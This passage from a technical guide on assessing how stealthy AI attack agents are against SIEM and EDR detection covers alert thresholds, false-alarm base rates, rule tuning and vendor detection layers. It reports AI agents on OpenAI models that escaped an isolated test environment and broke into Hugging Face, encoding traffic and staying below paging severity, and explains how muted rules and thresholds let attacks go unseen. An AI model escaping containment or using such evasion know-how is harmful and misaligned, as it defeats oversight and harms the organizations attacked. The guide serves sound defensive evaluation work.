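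Many SIEMs combine alerts by adding up their points. Suppose a SIEM opens an incident when a computer's total reaches a threshold, and an agent triggers three alerts on one computer, worth 20, 45 and 45 points, for a total of 110. If the threshold is 100, the third alert opens an incident. If it is 120, the alerts stay separate, and an analyst would have to notice the connection without help.

A published threshold of 100 still isn't enough to reproduce the result. If one of the 45-point alerts came from a second computer, the totals would be 65 and 45, and neither computer would reach 100. A SIEM that adds points by user account instead might still open the incident. If points expire after a day, a run that the lab paused overnight can end differently from an uninterrupted one. If the hospital had muted the 20-point rule because nobody reads low alerts, the total would be 90, so muting the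 rule would also have prevented the incident. The assessor has to report the points for each rule, what the SIEM adds them up by, and how long they last.

### Why a loose threshold can bury the true alerts

A low threshold catches more attacks, but it also raises more false alarms. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made the best-known version of this argument in 1999, when he applied Bayes' theorem to intrusion detection.

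Suppose that a network records a million events a day. Twenty of them are malicious, and the rules catch 70% of those, or 14. The analyst who opens an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real:

P(malicious | alert) = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

The answer depends mostly on the false-alert rate, the share of harmless events that raise an alert:

| False-alert rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Chance that an alert is real |
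|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 | about 10 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | about 1,000 | 1.4% |

If a rule set wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, nearly 99% of its alerts are false, because there are 999,980 harmless events and only 20 malicious ones. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the team in the first row needs four hours a day. The team in the second row needs 169 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. In the SOC logs that Prinos and Brush cite, true attacks made up about 0.01% of alerts, a much smaller share than in either row.

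On a cyber range with no benign activity, each configuration raises 14 alerts for 20 malicious events, so the assessor would give the agent the same stealth score. In a working company, one team would probably find the attack within hours, while the other might never get to it.

The argument does have a gap, which is that the calculation treats events one at a time. A defender needs only one good alert per attack. Suppose that the 20 malicious events belong to two attacks of ten events each, and that a stricter configuration catches only 20% of malicious events instead of 70%. If the catches are independent, each attack still raises at least one alert with probability

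1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

So a team can give up a lot of sensitivity to get rid of false alerts and still have a good chance of detecting a long attack. Assuming independence overstates that chance, since an agent that repeats one action will tend to trip the same rule every time or never. Even so, this tradeoff explains why a sensible security team may prefer settings that miss most malicious events, and why an assessor shouldn't assume that the hospital would set its detection rules to maximum sensitivity.

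Measuring the false-alert rate takes more benign activity than most tests include. AV-Comparatives tried five harmless administrative tasks on each product, separately from the attack. G Data and Sangfor passed all five, while Bitdefender, which had raised by far the most alerts during the attack, failed one. One would expect a product that raises more alerts during attacks to raise more false ones too, but five tasks are too few to measure the rate. A product that wrongly raised an alert on 45% of such tasks would still pass all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 5%). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 events, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless events in a row without an alert.

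The lab's pass mark is also lenient. A product can raise alerts in three of the five harmless tasks and still get its certificate.

### An intrusion with low-ranked alerts

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI models, which OpenAI said had escaped from an isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking ability. The break-in is a rare chance to apply the criteria to a real company with users and a security team.

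A well-known remark about the case is "There were alerts. They did not rise to the right level," but it is unclear who said it. SANS, a security training organization, attributes it to the debrief the victim's team gave afterwards. But another SANS page lists the same words among the questions security leaders asked at the debrief, so the speaker may well have been in the audience.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's first public account, doesn't contain the remark. It credits detection to a system that uses a language model to sort through security telemetry, and says that correlating several signals flagged the intrusion. It also lists a fix that points to the problem. A high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

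Hugging Face later published a more technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A summary of it by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, supports the substance of the remark. It reports that several layers of the security software, including the SIEM, produced signals, but their severity stayed too low. SANS adds that the alerts came in over a weekend and nobody on call got a page. By noze's daily figures, about two-thirds of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions fell on that Saturday and Sunday.

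Whether the attack counts as "detected" depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Did the intrusion meet it? |
|---|---|
| Telemetry | Yes, although some of the recorded traffic was unreadable at first |
| Any alert | Yes, from several systems |
| Severity high enough to page someone | No |
| Signals linked into an incident | Yes, but late |
| Timely action | Partly: the team cut off access after the agents had reached internal data |

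An assessor who uses the telemetry criterion in the first row should check that a person can understand the record, as well as that it exists. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The rest was also in the logs, but investigators couldn't read it until they had worked out the encoding.

The accounts disagree about the fourth row. According to noze's summary, the signals were never combined while the attack was running, but Hugging Face's disclosure says that correlating them exposed it. The security team cut the agents' network access on July 13, while the agents were still active, and SANS reports that the company had begun investigating before OpenAI made contact. So correlating the signals most likely did expose the attack, though days later than anyone would have wanted.

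According to SANS, detection failed because Hugging Face had tuned it for human attackers, and an agent "working slowly across multiple paths" never produced an event severe enough to page anyone. The claim that no event was severe enough is consistent with the other accounts, but "slowly" is harder to accept. The agent took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. Even on July 10, a day of quiet reconnaissance, it took 1,135 actions, or 47 an hour. Some of these actions took place outside Hugging Face's network, so its own systems would have recorded fewer. Still, the failure doesn't seem to have been caused by a shortage of events.

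Hugging Face's own description fits better. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that it had to correlate thousands of weak signals across several systems, and that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked. A stealth score that simply counts alerts would rate these agents as extremely noisy, even though they moved freely through several internal clusters for a weekend.

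### Measuring whether anyone could act in time

Even without a SOC on the range, the assessor can measure the lead time, the time between the first counted alert and the agent reaching its goal. The assessor can then compare it with how fast a team responds.

Say that an agent needs 90 minutes to reach its goal. Its first medium alert comes at minute 20 and its first high alert at minute 70, so the lead times are 70 and 20 minutes. Three teams might be watching:

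- One responds to high alerts within 15 minutes. It acts at minute 85 and stops the attack.
- Another responds to high alerts within 30 minutes. It acts at minute 100, which is too late.
- A third needs an hour but also reads medium alerts. It acts at minute 80 and stops the attack.

The third team is the slowest and does better than the second, because its threshold is lower. (It can only afford that threshold if its false alerts are few enough, as in the base-rate example.)

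If the same agent ran on faster hardware and did everything in half the time, the lead times would shrink to 35 and 10 minutes, and all three teams would be too late. Speed therefore leaves defenders less time to respond, but slowness can keep an agent below a count threshold, as with the failed logins. SANS estimates that AI attackers are about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks at gaining privileges and moving between computers. That figure combines research from three organizations, so it's a rough guide at best, but even a tenfold difference would cut a 20-minute lead to two minutes.

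Reporting lead times for each severity level is more useful than a single verdict of "in time" or "too late", because readers can compare them with their own response times. A hospital whose IT team goes home at five on Friday would need a lead time of more than 60 hours for an attack that starts that evening. At Hugging Face, which now pages someone within minutes, ten minutes might be enough if at least one alert is rated high.

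## Suppressing noisy rules

Lead times only help if somebody reads the alerts, and a team that gets more alerts than it can read has to suppress some. Defenders don't have this problem on an empty cyber range, because there is no ordinary activity to set off the rules. An assessor can therefore choose a sensible rule set and threshold and still test an agent against a configuration that no team would keep on a working network.

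### How many alerts teams receive

The most detailed count is in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 115 million network alerts that a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois logged between April 2018 and July 2022. The figures of 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day and 0.01% true attacks come from this study.

Those daily figures are averages for two separate periods, and the 0.01% applies only to the later, quieter one. It amounts to 1,114 alerts in 578 days, or about two a day rather than 13. Even that average is misleading, because 1,101 of the alerts came from a single break-in in November 2021. On nearly all the remaining days, no alert belonged to a successful attack. The center had nine security staff. Software automatically blocked the sources of 45% of the alerts, but nearly 14,000 a day remained.

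Two studies from Eindhoven University of Technology used data from SOCs that monitor other organizations' networks. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025) used five weeks of alerts from an educational institution. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) followed two customers of a commercial SOC for 390 days, during which the SOC reported 42 incidents. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI in security, gives far lower alert volumes.

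| Source | Period | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | April 2018 to August 2020 | about 135,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | December 2020 to July 2022 | about 25,000 |
| Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues | March to May 2022 | about 660,000 |
| Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues | 390 days from June 2022 | about 77,000 |
| *From Hype to ROI* | Published October 2026 | about 100 (median organization), nearly 1,000 (largest) |

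The Eindhoven figures include alerts from rules that the SOCs muted. The last row probably counts only the alerts left after tuning, since the paper is about the work that reaches analysts. An assessor who takes a "typical" alert volume from the literature should check whether it was counted before or after tuning, because the two counts can differ a thousandfold.

### Where the noise comes from

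Most of these alerts came from rules working as intended. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of the later alerts as "benign triggers", meaning the rule matched correctly but the activity had an acceptable explanation. Another 27% were failed attacks, and the researchers couldn't explain the remaining 24%. The largest groups of benign triggers were 2.7 million alerts from security tests by outside firms working with the center, 2.6 million from logging failures, and 1.4 million from partner projects' websites that ran on the center's own addresses.

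Noisy rules differ from one network to another. Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues describe a rule that looks for the default label that programs written in the Go language attach to web requests. Some malware uses this label, but so do harmless applications, and just one of these applications can trigger the rule with every request it makes. On a network without such an application, the rule might not fire for years.

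The noise also comes from very few rules. The commercial SOC had about 290,000 rules, but only 791 of those meant to prompt an investigation fired in 390 days, and about 80% of the 791 raised less than one alert a day. A team can remove most of its workload by muting a handful of rules, so muting is tempting.

### Ways to mute a rule

| Method | What the team still receives | Effect on a stealth score |
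|---|---|---|
| Switch the rule off | Nothing from that rule | Runs that only this rule caught become unseen |
| Exclude a host, user or program | Alerts from everywhere else | Such runs become unseen if the alerts came from the excluded source |
| Limit repeats | The first alert in each period | Alert counts fall, but the run usually stays detected |
| Merge duplicates | One summary alert | The same, with some details lost |
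| Filter finished alerts | Whatever the filter passes | Depends on how many true alerts the filter drops |

In the November 2021 break-in, 1,069 of the 1,101 alerts were for the same kind of web login attempt, and Yang and colleagues count only five types of alert. If the SOC had allowed one alert per type, a score based on the number of alerts would have dropped from 1,101 to 5, while a score based on whether any alert fired would not have changed.

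Limiting repeats can still hide an attack when benign activity uses up the allowance. Suppose a rule may alert once an hour for each computer. A harmless task triggers it at 10:05, and the agent meets the same condition at 10:20. No new alert appears, so the assessor records a miss. (Microsoft Defender's hourly limit on reported events can have the same effect.)

Merging alerts makes it harder to match them to actions later. The center's software summarized each network scan in one alert and left out the list of scanned computers. As a result, Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the center deletes after two years. An assessor should save the original alerts before merging them, because separating them afterwards may be impossible.

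The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) distinguishes tuning, which reduces the number of alerts that rules raise, from filtering, which discards alerts after they are raised, without changing the rules. Designers of filters try to discard as many alerts as possible while losing few true ones, typically under 2% in working systems. If an attack raises a single alert, the filter would then have roughly a 2% chance, at most, of discarding it. If the team switched off the rule instead, the attack would raise no alert at all.

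### What teams pay attention to when they mute

For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people who write or manage network detection rules at nine organizations. The interviews took place between June 2020 and March 2022. All 17 people judged a rule by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false alerts, but only three mentioned missed attacks. This is understandable, because everyone on shift notices a flood of alerts but usually sees no sign of a missed attack.

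When a vendor's rule is noisy, teams also tend to switch it off entirely rather than edit it, because the next update would overwrite their changes. One interviewee described a vendor's rule that treated any use of an outdated file-sharing protocol as malicious. The rule "broke everything" because many clients still used the protocol for ordinary work.

Another interviewee's company tests new rules on its largest clients' traffic and takes a lack of alerts as a sign of quality. This keeps out noisy rules, but it would also let through a rule with a typo that stops it from ever firing.

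A team that mutes too little can also miss attacks. In August 2026, CISA described two simulated intrusions its staff had carried out at critical infrastructure organizations. According to Security Affairs' *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, one organization's SOC was receiving thousands of false alerts, many rated more severe than the alerts from the intrusion. The SOC's staff reviewed some of the real alerts but marked them as false because they couldn't work out who owned the system involved or what it was for. Meanwhile, CISA's testers read the SOC's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

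WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the other organization, a water utility, responded much better to nearly identical methods. The two organizations may differ in many ways besides tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. But the case shows that switching on every rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an attack. On a range without a SOC, an assessor would have counted those alerts as detections.

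### A range without users

On an empty range, nobody has to read false alerts, so the assessor has no reason to mute the rules that produce them. The agent then triggers rules that a working SOC would have silenced in its first month, which makes it look easier to detect than it would be in practice.

If the regional hospital's IT team installs updates with PsExec on 40 computers every morning, the medium-severity PsExec rule raises 40 false alerts a day, and the team will soon mute it for the account that does the updates. On a range where no administrator uses PsExec, the rule stays on and catches the agent every time, even if the agent has taken over the update account.

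*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish experiment that gives an idea of how much user activity matters. Automated defenders used Wazuh alerts to protect a network of 37 virtual machines, and could shut down or isolate machines. The researchers penalized them both for the attacker's successes and for the disruption they caused themselves. In some trials, simulated employees sent emails, opened files and used internal websites, and a simulated administrator sometimes ran commands through PsExec and similar tools.

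The simulated users raised the defenders' total costs by 80% to 109% against an attacker that headed fairly directly for its target, mainly because the defenders reacted to false alerts. The increase was only 5% to 14% against an attacker that explored more widely. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that this attacker was already setting off similar alerts on the employees' machines.

Copying suppressions from another network can cause the opposite error. Suppose a bank has excluded a backup program from several rules because its nightly runs triggered them. If the assessor copies those exclusions to a hospital range that doesn't use the program, the exclusions remove no false alerts but may still hide part of an attack.

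This can happen without anyone deciding to copy anything, because public rules already contain exclusions. In August 2026, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to the SigmaHQ collection. They found that maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them only 304 times, and they estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. (Their software finds exclusions automatically, and in a hand-checked sample about 83% of its finds were correct, so the counts are approximate.)

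Each exclusion probably made sense at the time. One stopped alerts triggered by Microsoft Defender upgrades. But some rules were the collection's only coverage of an attack technique, and exclusions lasted about as long on those rules as on the others, so nobody seems to have reviewed the risky exclusions first. "Untuned" Sigma rules therefore already include years of tuning decisions that other people made for other networks.

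### A tuning procedure

To build the tuned profile, the assessor needs benign activity and an alert budget. The work should go in this order:

1. **Set the budget.** Divide the time available for reading alerts by the time each one takes. At ten minutes an alert, 50 alerts a day occupy one person for a little over eight hours. One SOC in Vermeer and colleagues' interviews could process about 300 a day. The hospital's IT team, with perhaps one hour a day to spare, could manage six.
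2. **Generate benign activity.** Include administrators, backups, software updates and security scans as well as office work. Microsoft's advice to watch false alerts for 30 days is a good target. If that is too long, the test period should at least include one of each weekly and monthly task.
3. **Measure each rule's false alerts.** With no attacker on the network, every alert is false, so the rate is simply the number of alerts divided by the number of days.
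4. **Adjust for size.** If 20 computers on the range stand for 400 at the hospital, multiply the alerts from ordinary computers by 20. Alerts from a single central server need no adjustment.
5. **Mute rules until the total fits the budget.** Start with the noisiest, and decide beforehand when to exclude one program and when to switch off the whole rule.
6. **Check the result on fresh days of benign activity,** since a rule can be quiet one week and noisy the next.
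7. **Freeze the configuration, then start the attack runs.**

The range should settle before step 3. Nyberg and colleagues waited half an hour after restoring their network to its starting state. Windows services and the mail server kept producing events even with no users or attacker present.

The assessor should leave quiet rules in place, because removing them saves almost no reading time and they can matter a great deal. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues found that 10 of the 42 incidents were caught only by rules last updated more than two years earlier.

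Here is an invented example with five rules and a budget of 50 false alerts a day:

| Rule | False alerts a day | Total left after muting this rule and all noisier ones |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 96 |
| B | 60 | 36 |
| C | 30 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 |

The five rules raise 496 false alerts a day. Muting rule A leaves 96, which is still too many, and muting rule B as well leaves 36. The assessor then stops muting rules and starts the attack runs.

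Suppose an agent makes ten runs. Only rule B would catch it in four of them, C, D or E would catch it in three, and no rule would catch it in the other three. With all the rules on, the stealth score is 30%. With A and B muted, the four runs that only B would catch also count as undetected, so the score rises to 70% even though the agent's behavior is the same.

If a single backup program causes 50 of B's 60 false alerts, the assessor can also meet the same budget by excluding that program and keeping the rest of the rule. The total is then 10 + 30 + 5 + 1 = 46. The score stays at 30% unless the agent's actions fall under the exclusion. Since "tuned to 50 false alerts a day" could mean a score of either 30% or 70%, a reader needs to know which suppressions the assessor used.

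A more capable team would probably write the exclusion. The hospital can't permanently edit its vendor rules, so it might well switch B off. The assessor should decide which response to assume from the description of the organization, before anyone knows which rules catch the agent.

### Tuning after seeing the attack

If the assessor already has attack data, the tuning can bias the score in either direction.

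Tuning rules with knowledge of which runs each one catches can make the agent seem easier to detect than it would be in practice. An assessor who knows that rule B alone catches four of the runs will be reluctant to switch it off, and will look for an exclusion that keeps those alerts. A real team doesn't have this knowledge when it tunes its rules.

Suppressing noisy rules can also make the agent seem stealthier than it is. Suppose someone practiced the attack while the benign activity was being recorded, and the practice runs added 45 alerts a day from rule D. D now seems to raise 50 false alerts a day instead of 5, and the total is 541. If the assessor mutes the noisiest rules in order, A and B go first, and then D goes because it detected the attack, leaving 31 alerts a day.

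Machine learning researchers call this kind of mistake data snooping, where a system learns from data it wouldn't have in real use. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues did it knowingly when they tested software that classifies alerts. They copied some attack examples from the test data into the training data because the software would otherwise have had no attacks to learn from. They argue this is acceptable for their purpose, since every configuration they compared had the same advantage.

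That defense wouldn't work for comparing two AI agents if the assessor tuned the rules on data from only one of them. The tuned rules would be overfitted to that agent, just like rules written from its runs.

Nyberg and colleagues faced a similar problem. They added 586 Sigma rules to Wazuh's defaults, leaving out rules for services their network didn't have, and then had to decide which rules indicated which attack step, such as an attempt to connect to a machine. To do this, they ran their automated attacker and the simulated users for a week and assigned the alerts that appeared to 11 attack steps by hand.

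They acknowledge that this introduced some bias, because they knew which of the enabled rules had fired. A different attacker might trigger rules that stayed silent that week, and the defenders would never learn of those alerts unless the rules belonged to a group already on the list. The known attacker would then seem less stealthy than the new one merely because of which rules were on the list.

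User activity in the data was only a partial safeguard. Nyberg and colleagues assigned most of the alerts they saw to an attack step, whether the attacker or a user had caused them, because they preferred false alerts to missed attacks. In their trials without an attacker, each attack step was falsely reported in an average of 1.7% of time steps without users and 3.3% with users. At one time step every 30 seconds, that is about four false reports per attack step in two hours without users, and eight with users.

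They didn't measure missed attacks in the same way, but they did find that a technical fault had kept one attack step, connecting to other parts of the network, from ever matching an event. A second week of attacks, set aside for checking, might have revealed the fault earlier.

The simplest protection is to tune on benign activity alone. If the assessor needs attack data to check that the rules work, that data should come from a different attacker than the agents under test.

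### Whether simulated users are good enough

Simulated users may be too simple to tune against. They follow schedules and use a few programs, while real networks are full of oddities. In Yang and colleagues' data, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and never documented. Someone designing a simulation would probably not think to include a scanner like that.

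The objection is right that users who are too tidy make the agent look easier to detect than it is, because they raise too few false alerts and the assessor then mutes too few rules. But a range with no users makes this error worse, so this is a reason to improve the simulation rather than drop it.

Real traffic is a possible substitute. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues replayed recordings of ten successful attacks among the educational institution's real traffic, changing the addresses so that the attacks seemed to come from that network. The attacks raised 616 of the 24.5 million alerts. The researchers then applied the kinds of suppressions the SOC used. With the most aggressive version, which muted rules for every computer instead of only for noisy computers, the share of alerts that came from attacks rose from about 1 in 40,000 to roughly 1 in 100.

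Replaying attacks gives realistic noise, but it suits network sensors better than EDR, which monitors programs as they run. A recorded attack also can't change in response to what the attacker would find, which is a serious limitation when the attacker is an AI agent that chooses each step as it goes.

Where replay isn't possible, the assessor can test how much the simplicity of the simulated users matters by multiplying the measured false alerts and tuning the rules again. If real users were three times as noisy, the five rules in the example would raise 1,200, 180, 90, 15 and 3 false alerts a day. Muting A and B would leave 108, so the assessor would have to mute C too, leaving 18. If D or E also caught every run that C caught, the stealth score stays at 70% and the users' simplicity didn't affect it. If C was the only rule to catch three of the runs, the score rises to 100%, and the assessor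 should report both scores.

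## Separating the assessor's rules from the product's own decisions

An assessor can tune only the rules that a product exposes. Commercial EDR products also have vendor-run components that can raise alerts or lock out an attacker even when the assessor hasn't switched on any rules. The assessor can't see how these components work and can change only a few of their settings. When two agents get different stealth scores, the difference may be due to something the vendor did.

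### What the vendor controls

Microsoft Defender XDR combines Microsoft's EDR with monitoring of accounts, email and cloud services. Its automatic attack disruption component links signals from these sources into a single incident, identifies the accounts and computers the attacker is using, and contains them. Containing an account temporarily blocks its access to files and connections on protected computers without disabling it. Microsoft says the component uses several kinds of machine-learning models, including neural networks and small language models. Microsoft releases new detectors in stages and keeps re-evaluating them, so two customers with identical settings may have different detection.

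Customers get a few coarse controls. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, they can exempt particular accounts, network addresses or groups of computers, and choose how much automation each group gets. To opt out completely, they have to open a support case, after which the automatic actions stop but the alerts continue.

An assessor can easily leave this component on by accident. Microsoft notes that the component can act on a computer whatever mode the antivirus software is in, including passive mode. An assessor who sets the antivirus to passive might assume that the whole product is in detect-only mode, and then see Defender lock out the agent halfway through a run.

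Vendors also revise their ordinary alerts. Microsoft's *Monthly news* (2025) announced a change to how Defender detects password guessing and warned that alerts might increase. Later that September, Microsoft's *Detections improvements to reduce noise and improve accuracy* (2025) announced that updates to nine other detections might reduce alerts. Neither change required customers to adjust their settings, so an assessor who tested one agent in July and another in November would have unknowingly used two different detection configurations.

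Some products let the assessor keep the vendor's detection content fixed between tests. Elastic's *Configure updates for protection artifacts* describes how a customer can freeze this content at a chosen date. Versions expire after 18 months, although a customer already using one can keep it. Elastic advises against freezing updates on working networks, but on a cyber range it lets the assessor test a model released next spring against the same detection content as one released today.

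### Twenty attacks on one network

Prinos and Brush, whose counting problems with the PsExec rule were described earlier, provide the best evidence on how much the vendor's part matters. They set up seven Windows computers and one Linux computer on a test network with three Windows domains. NodeZero attacked the network while Defender XDR monitored it, and each attack took one or two hours.

The study tested defending agents. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, read the results of each attack and chose which Defender policies to deploy before the next one. Each model completed four runs, and the two models shared a baseline attack in each run, with no policies deployed. In total, there were four baseline attacks and 16 later attacks over nine days.

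The 20 runs produced 2,388 attacker events and about 207,000 of what Prinos and Brush call "defensive alerts". That is over 10,000 per run on eight computers, so most are probably event records that no analyst would see as separate alerts.

The study is limited as evidence about stealth because it covers one lab, one product and one attacker, and 20 runs are few when the attacker varies its path each time. NodeZero may also behave differently from an AI agent built on a general-purpose language model. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero and has a commercial interest in showing that EDR products miss attacks. These limits don't make their counts wrong, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to other products.

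### Rules that fired on the wrong programs

The credential-theft rule mentioned earlier is meant to stop programs from reading passwords out of LSASS, the Windows process that holds them. Its 55 events against 370 attempts look like a detection rate of 15%. To find out whether the rule had caught the attacker, Prinos and Brush checked which program had set it off each time. They give two different answers:

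| Program that set off the rule | Detailed breakdown | Later summary |
|---|---|---|
| Windows' service host | 38 events (69%) | 89% |
| Software from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | 4 events (7%) | 11% |
| Other programs | 13 events (24%) | None |

The difference matters because some of the 13 other events came from the command prompt and PowerShell, which both attackers and Windows itself use. If all 13 came from the attacker, the rule matched at most 13 of 370 attempts (3.5%), unless one event represented several attempts. If the later summary is right, the rule matched none. In both cases, the 15% is mostly false alerts.

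The PsExec rule did better. Of its 47 events, 19 came from processes that NodeZero's remote commands had started, 12 from the command prompt, and 16 from NodeZero's own programs. Yet both rules scored 0% under the 60-second requirement. A score of 0% can therefore come from a rule that fires on the wrong programs or one that fires correctly but has poor records.

The records are poor partly by design. Microsoft's *Monitor attack surface reduction (ASR) rule activity* describes the hourly limit on reported events as a feature of Defender's search tool, which labels each event with the time it first occurred in that hour.

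This limit doesn't fully explain the zero, because the first event in each hour should still have the right time. The typical gap between rule events and matching actions was 8 to 24 minutes. The two logs' clocks may have been out of sync, or the logs may have recorded different moments as the start of an action. An assessor can easily check this by running one harmless command that triggers a rule and comparing its timestamps in the two logs.

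Prinos and Brush also looked for blocks that Defender never reported. NodeZero recorded 15 cases in which a target computer had fetched NodeZero's program but something stopped it from running. For 13 of them, Defender had logged a block on the same computer within five minutes. The statement that 13% of interventions were missing from Defender's records is based only on the other two. With only 15 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

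It could also be higher than the matching suggests. One baseline run had 991 containment events. If Defender had spread them evenly over two hours and seven Windows computers, every ten-minute window on each computer would have had about 12. In a run that busy, almost any failed action would have a block nearby by chance.

### Who gets credit for a block

Prinos and Brush sorted blocks by the type of event Defender recorded, to separate the defending agents' work from Microsoft's. One type comes from attack surface reduction rules, which the agents could switch on. Another records that Defender stopped a contained user from doing something, and only Microsoft's layer produces it. Prinos and Brush call this layer "automated investigation and response", while Microsoft describes user containment under "attack disruption". There were no blocks in the third category, which covered firewall and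 application control.

| Group of runs | Model choosing the policies | Runs | Rule blocks | Containment blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude | 3 | 14 | 794 |
| 1 | Cisco | 2 | 12 | 607 |
| 2 | Claude | 2 | 5 | 762 |
| 2 | Cisco | 3 | 3 | 1,563 |
| 3 | Claude | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | Cisco | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | Claude | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | Cisco | 1 | 0 | 926 |

The rules account for 51 of 4,758 blocks, or 1.1%. Someone who saw only the total number of blocks would have credited the agents' policies with thousands that Microsoft's software made by itself. The rules' share ranges from 0% to 71%, although the 71% is only five blocks out of seven.

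But the 1.1% probably understates what the rules did, because the two kinds of block aren't comparable. Each rule block is a single match, whereas one decision to contain an account can produce hundreds of blocks, one for each thing the user then can't do, such as opening a file. Prinos and Brush found that Defender contained essentially one account, the one from which NodeZero began. If Defender made one containment decision in each of the 16 runs, the comparison would be 51 rule blocks to 16 decisions, and the rules' share would be 76%. An assessor should count containment decisions separately from the blocks that follow them.

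The rule counts don't match either. The 55 and 47 events in the text add up to 102, twice the 51 in the breakdown. The larger number may include events from rules in log-only mode, which record a match without blocking anything, or it may count events twice.

Containment also makes the starting account part of the test. If Defender reacts more readily to some accounts than others, two agents that start from different accounts face different levels of defense.

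### Why the same attack gave different results

The most surprising result is the difference between two baseline runs on the same network, both with no policies deployed. Defender recorded 111 containment events on May 18 and 991 on May 20. An assessor who had tested one agent on each day would have found a ninefold difference even if the agents had behaved identically.

Prinos and Brush present this as evidence that the vendor's layer changes by itself. They may be right, since kinds of containment event they hadn't seen before also appeared during the study. But they also report that in early trials, alerts from earlier attacks stayed open and raised Defender's risk rating for the computers, so it intervened sooner in later attacks. In some early runs, Defender contained accounts and isolated computers so fast that the attacks produced almost no data. The researchers introduced a full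 cleanup between runs only after both of these baselines, so alerts from runs in the two days between the baselines could explain much of the increase.

The next two baselines, after the cleanup began, had only 2 and 71 containment events, which supports this explanation. But a later result from the fourth group doesn't fit. Cisco's model proposed only to disable a protection that was already off, so its single run effectively repeated the baseline, yet containment events rose from 71 to 924. The cleanup may have missed something, Microsoft may have changed the software, or NodeZero may have taken a path with more blocked file requests. The study can't show which of these caused the rise because the attack differed in every run.

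Leftover state can raise or lower a stealth score. An agent that inherits open alerts may trigger more containment, which makes it look easier to detect. But if Defender locks it out after five minutes, the agent may raise few alerts and look stealthy, so the assessor should report how far each agent got.

A product that learns from past activity can also make later agents look quieter. Defender for Identity, the part of the suite that monitors Windows accounts, learns what behavior is normal over periods of up to about a month. Microsoft advises testers to avoid accounts and computers that regularly run attack simulations, because the software learns to treat that activity as normal. If many runs on a range use the same account, later runs may raise fewer alerts than the first.

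### Resetting the range between runs

Restoring every computer from a saved copy is necessary but doesn't clear what the vendor stores in its cloud. Prinos and Brush removed all deployed policies from the computers, closed open alerts and incidents, released isolated computers and reset risk ratings. They could do most of this with software but had to release contained users by hand in Microsoft's web portal. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes a central list of automatic actions, which the assessor can check for anything still in force.

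The behavior a product has learned is harder to clear. The assessor can use fresh accounts, but some detections then need weeks of ordinary activity before they work well. Defender for Identity has a test mode that raises alerts without waiting for the learning periods. Microsoft limits it to 60 days and warns that it also produces alerts about legitimate activity. Test mode is useful for comparing agents on a new range, but its results come from a more sensitive configuration than most companies use.

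The assessor should decide before testing which state to reset and which to keep. *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), from AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for security testing, gives the same advice. The guidelines cover products that protect AI agents rather than products that detect them, but the problem is the same. Some history is realistic for a working company, so the assessor might keep a month of normal activity while clearing every trace of earlier attacks.

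### Repeating a fixed attack

Even a careful reset can't undo an update from the vendor. To notice such an update, the assessor needs a reference attack, which is a short script that performs the same actions in the same order, from the same account and at the same pace every time. An automated penetration tester like NodeZero is a poor choice because it varies its path. The script should trigger some of the assessor's own rules and some of the vendor's detections, so that the assessor can see a change in either.

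AMTSO's guide to antivirus testing, *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2009), points out that testers can't freeze a product that depends on the vendor's servers. It recommends testing products in parallel where possible, keeping a matching control system for reference, and recording software versions at the beginning or end of a long test. In a stealth test, the assessor should record the versions and run the reference attack at both the beginning and the end.

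One run at each point isn't enough, because the result also varies by chance. The assessor might run the script three times before testing the agents and three times afterwards. If nothing has changed and no two counts are equal, there is still a 10% chance that the later counts will all be higher, or all be lower, than every earlier one. With four runs at each point, the chance falls to about 3%.

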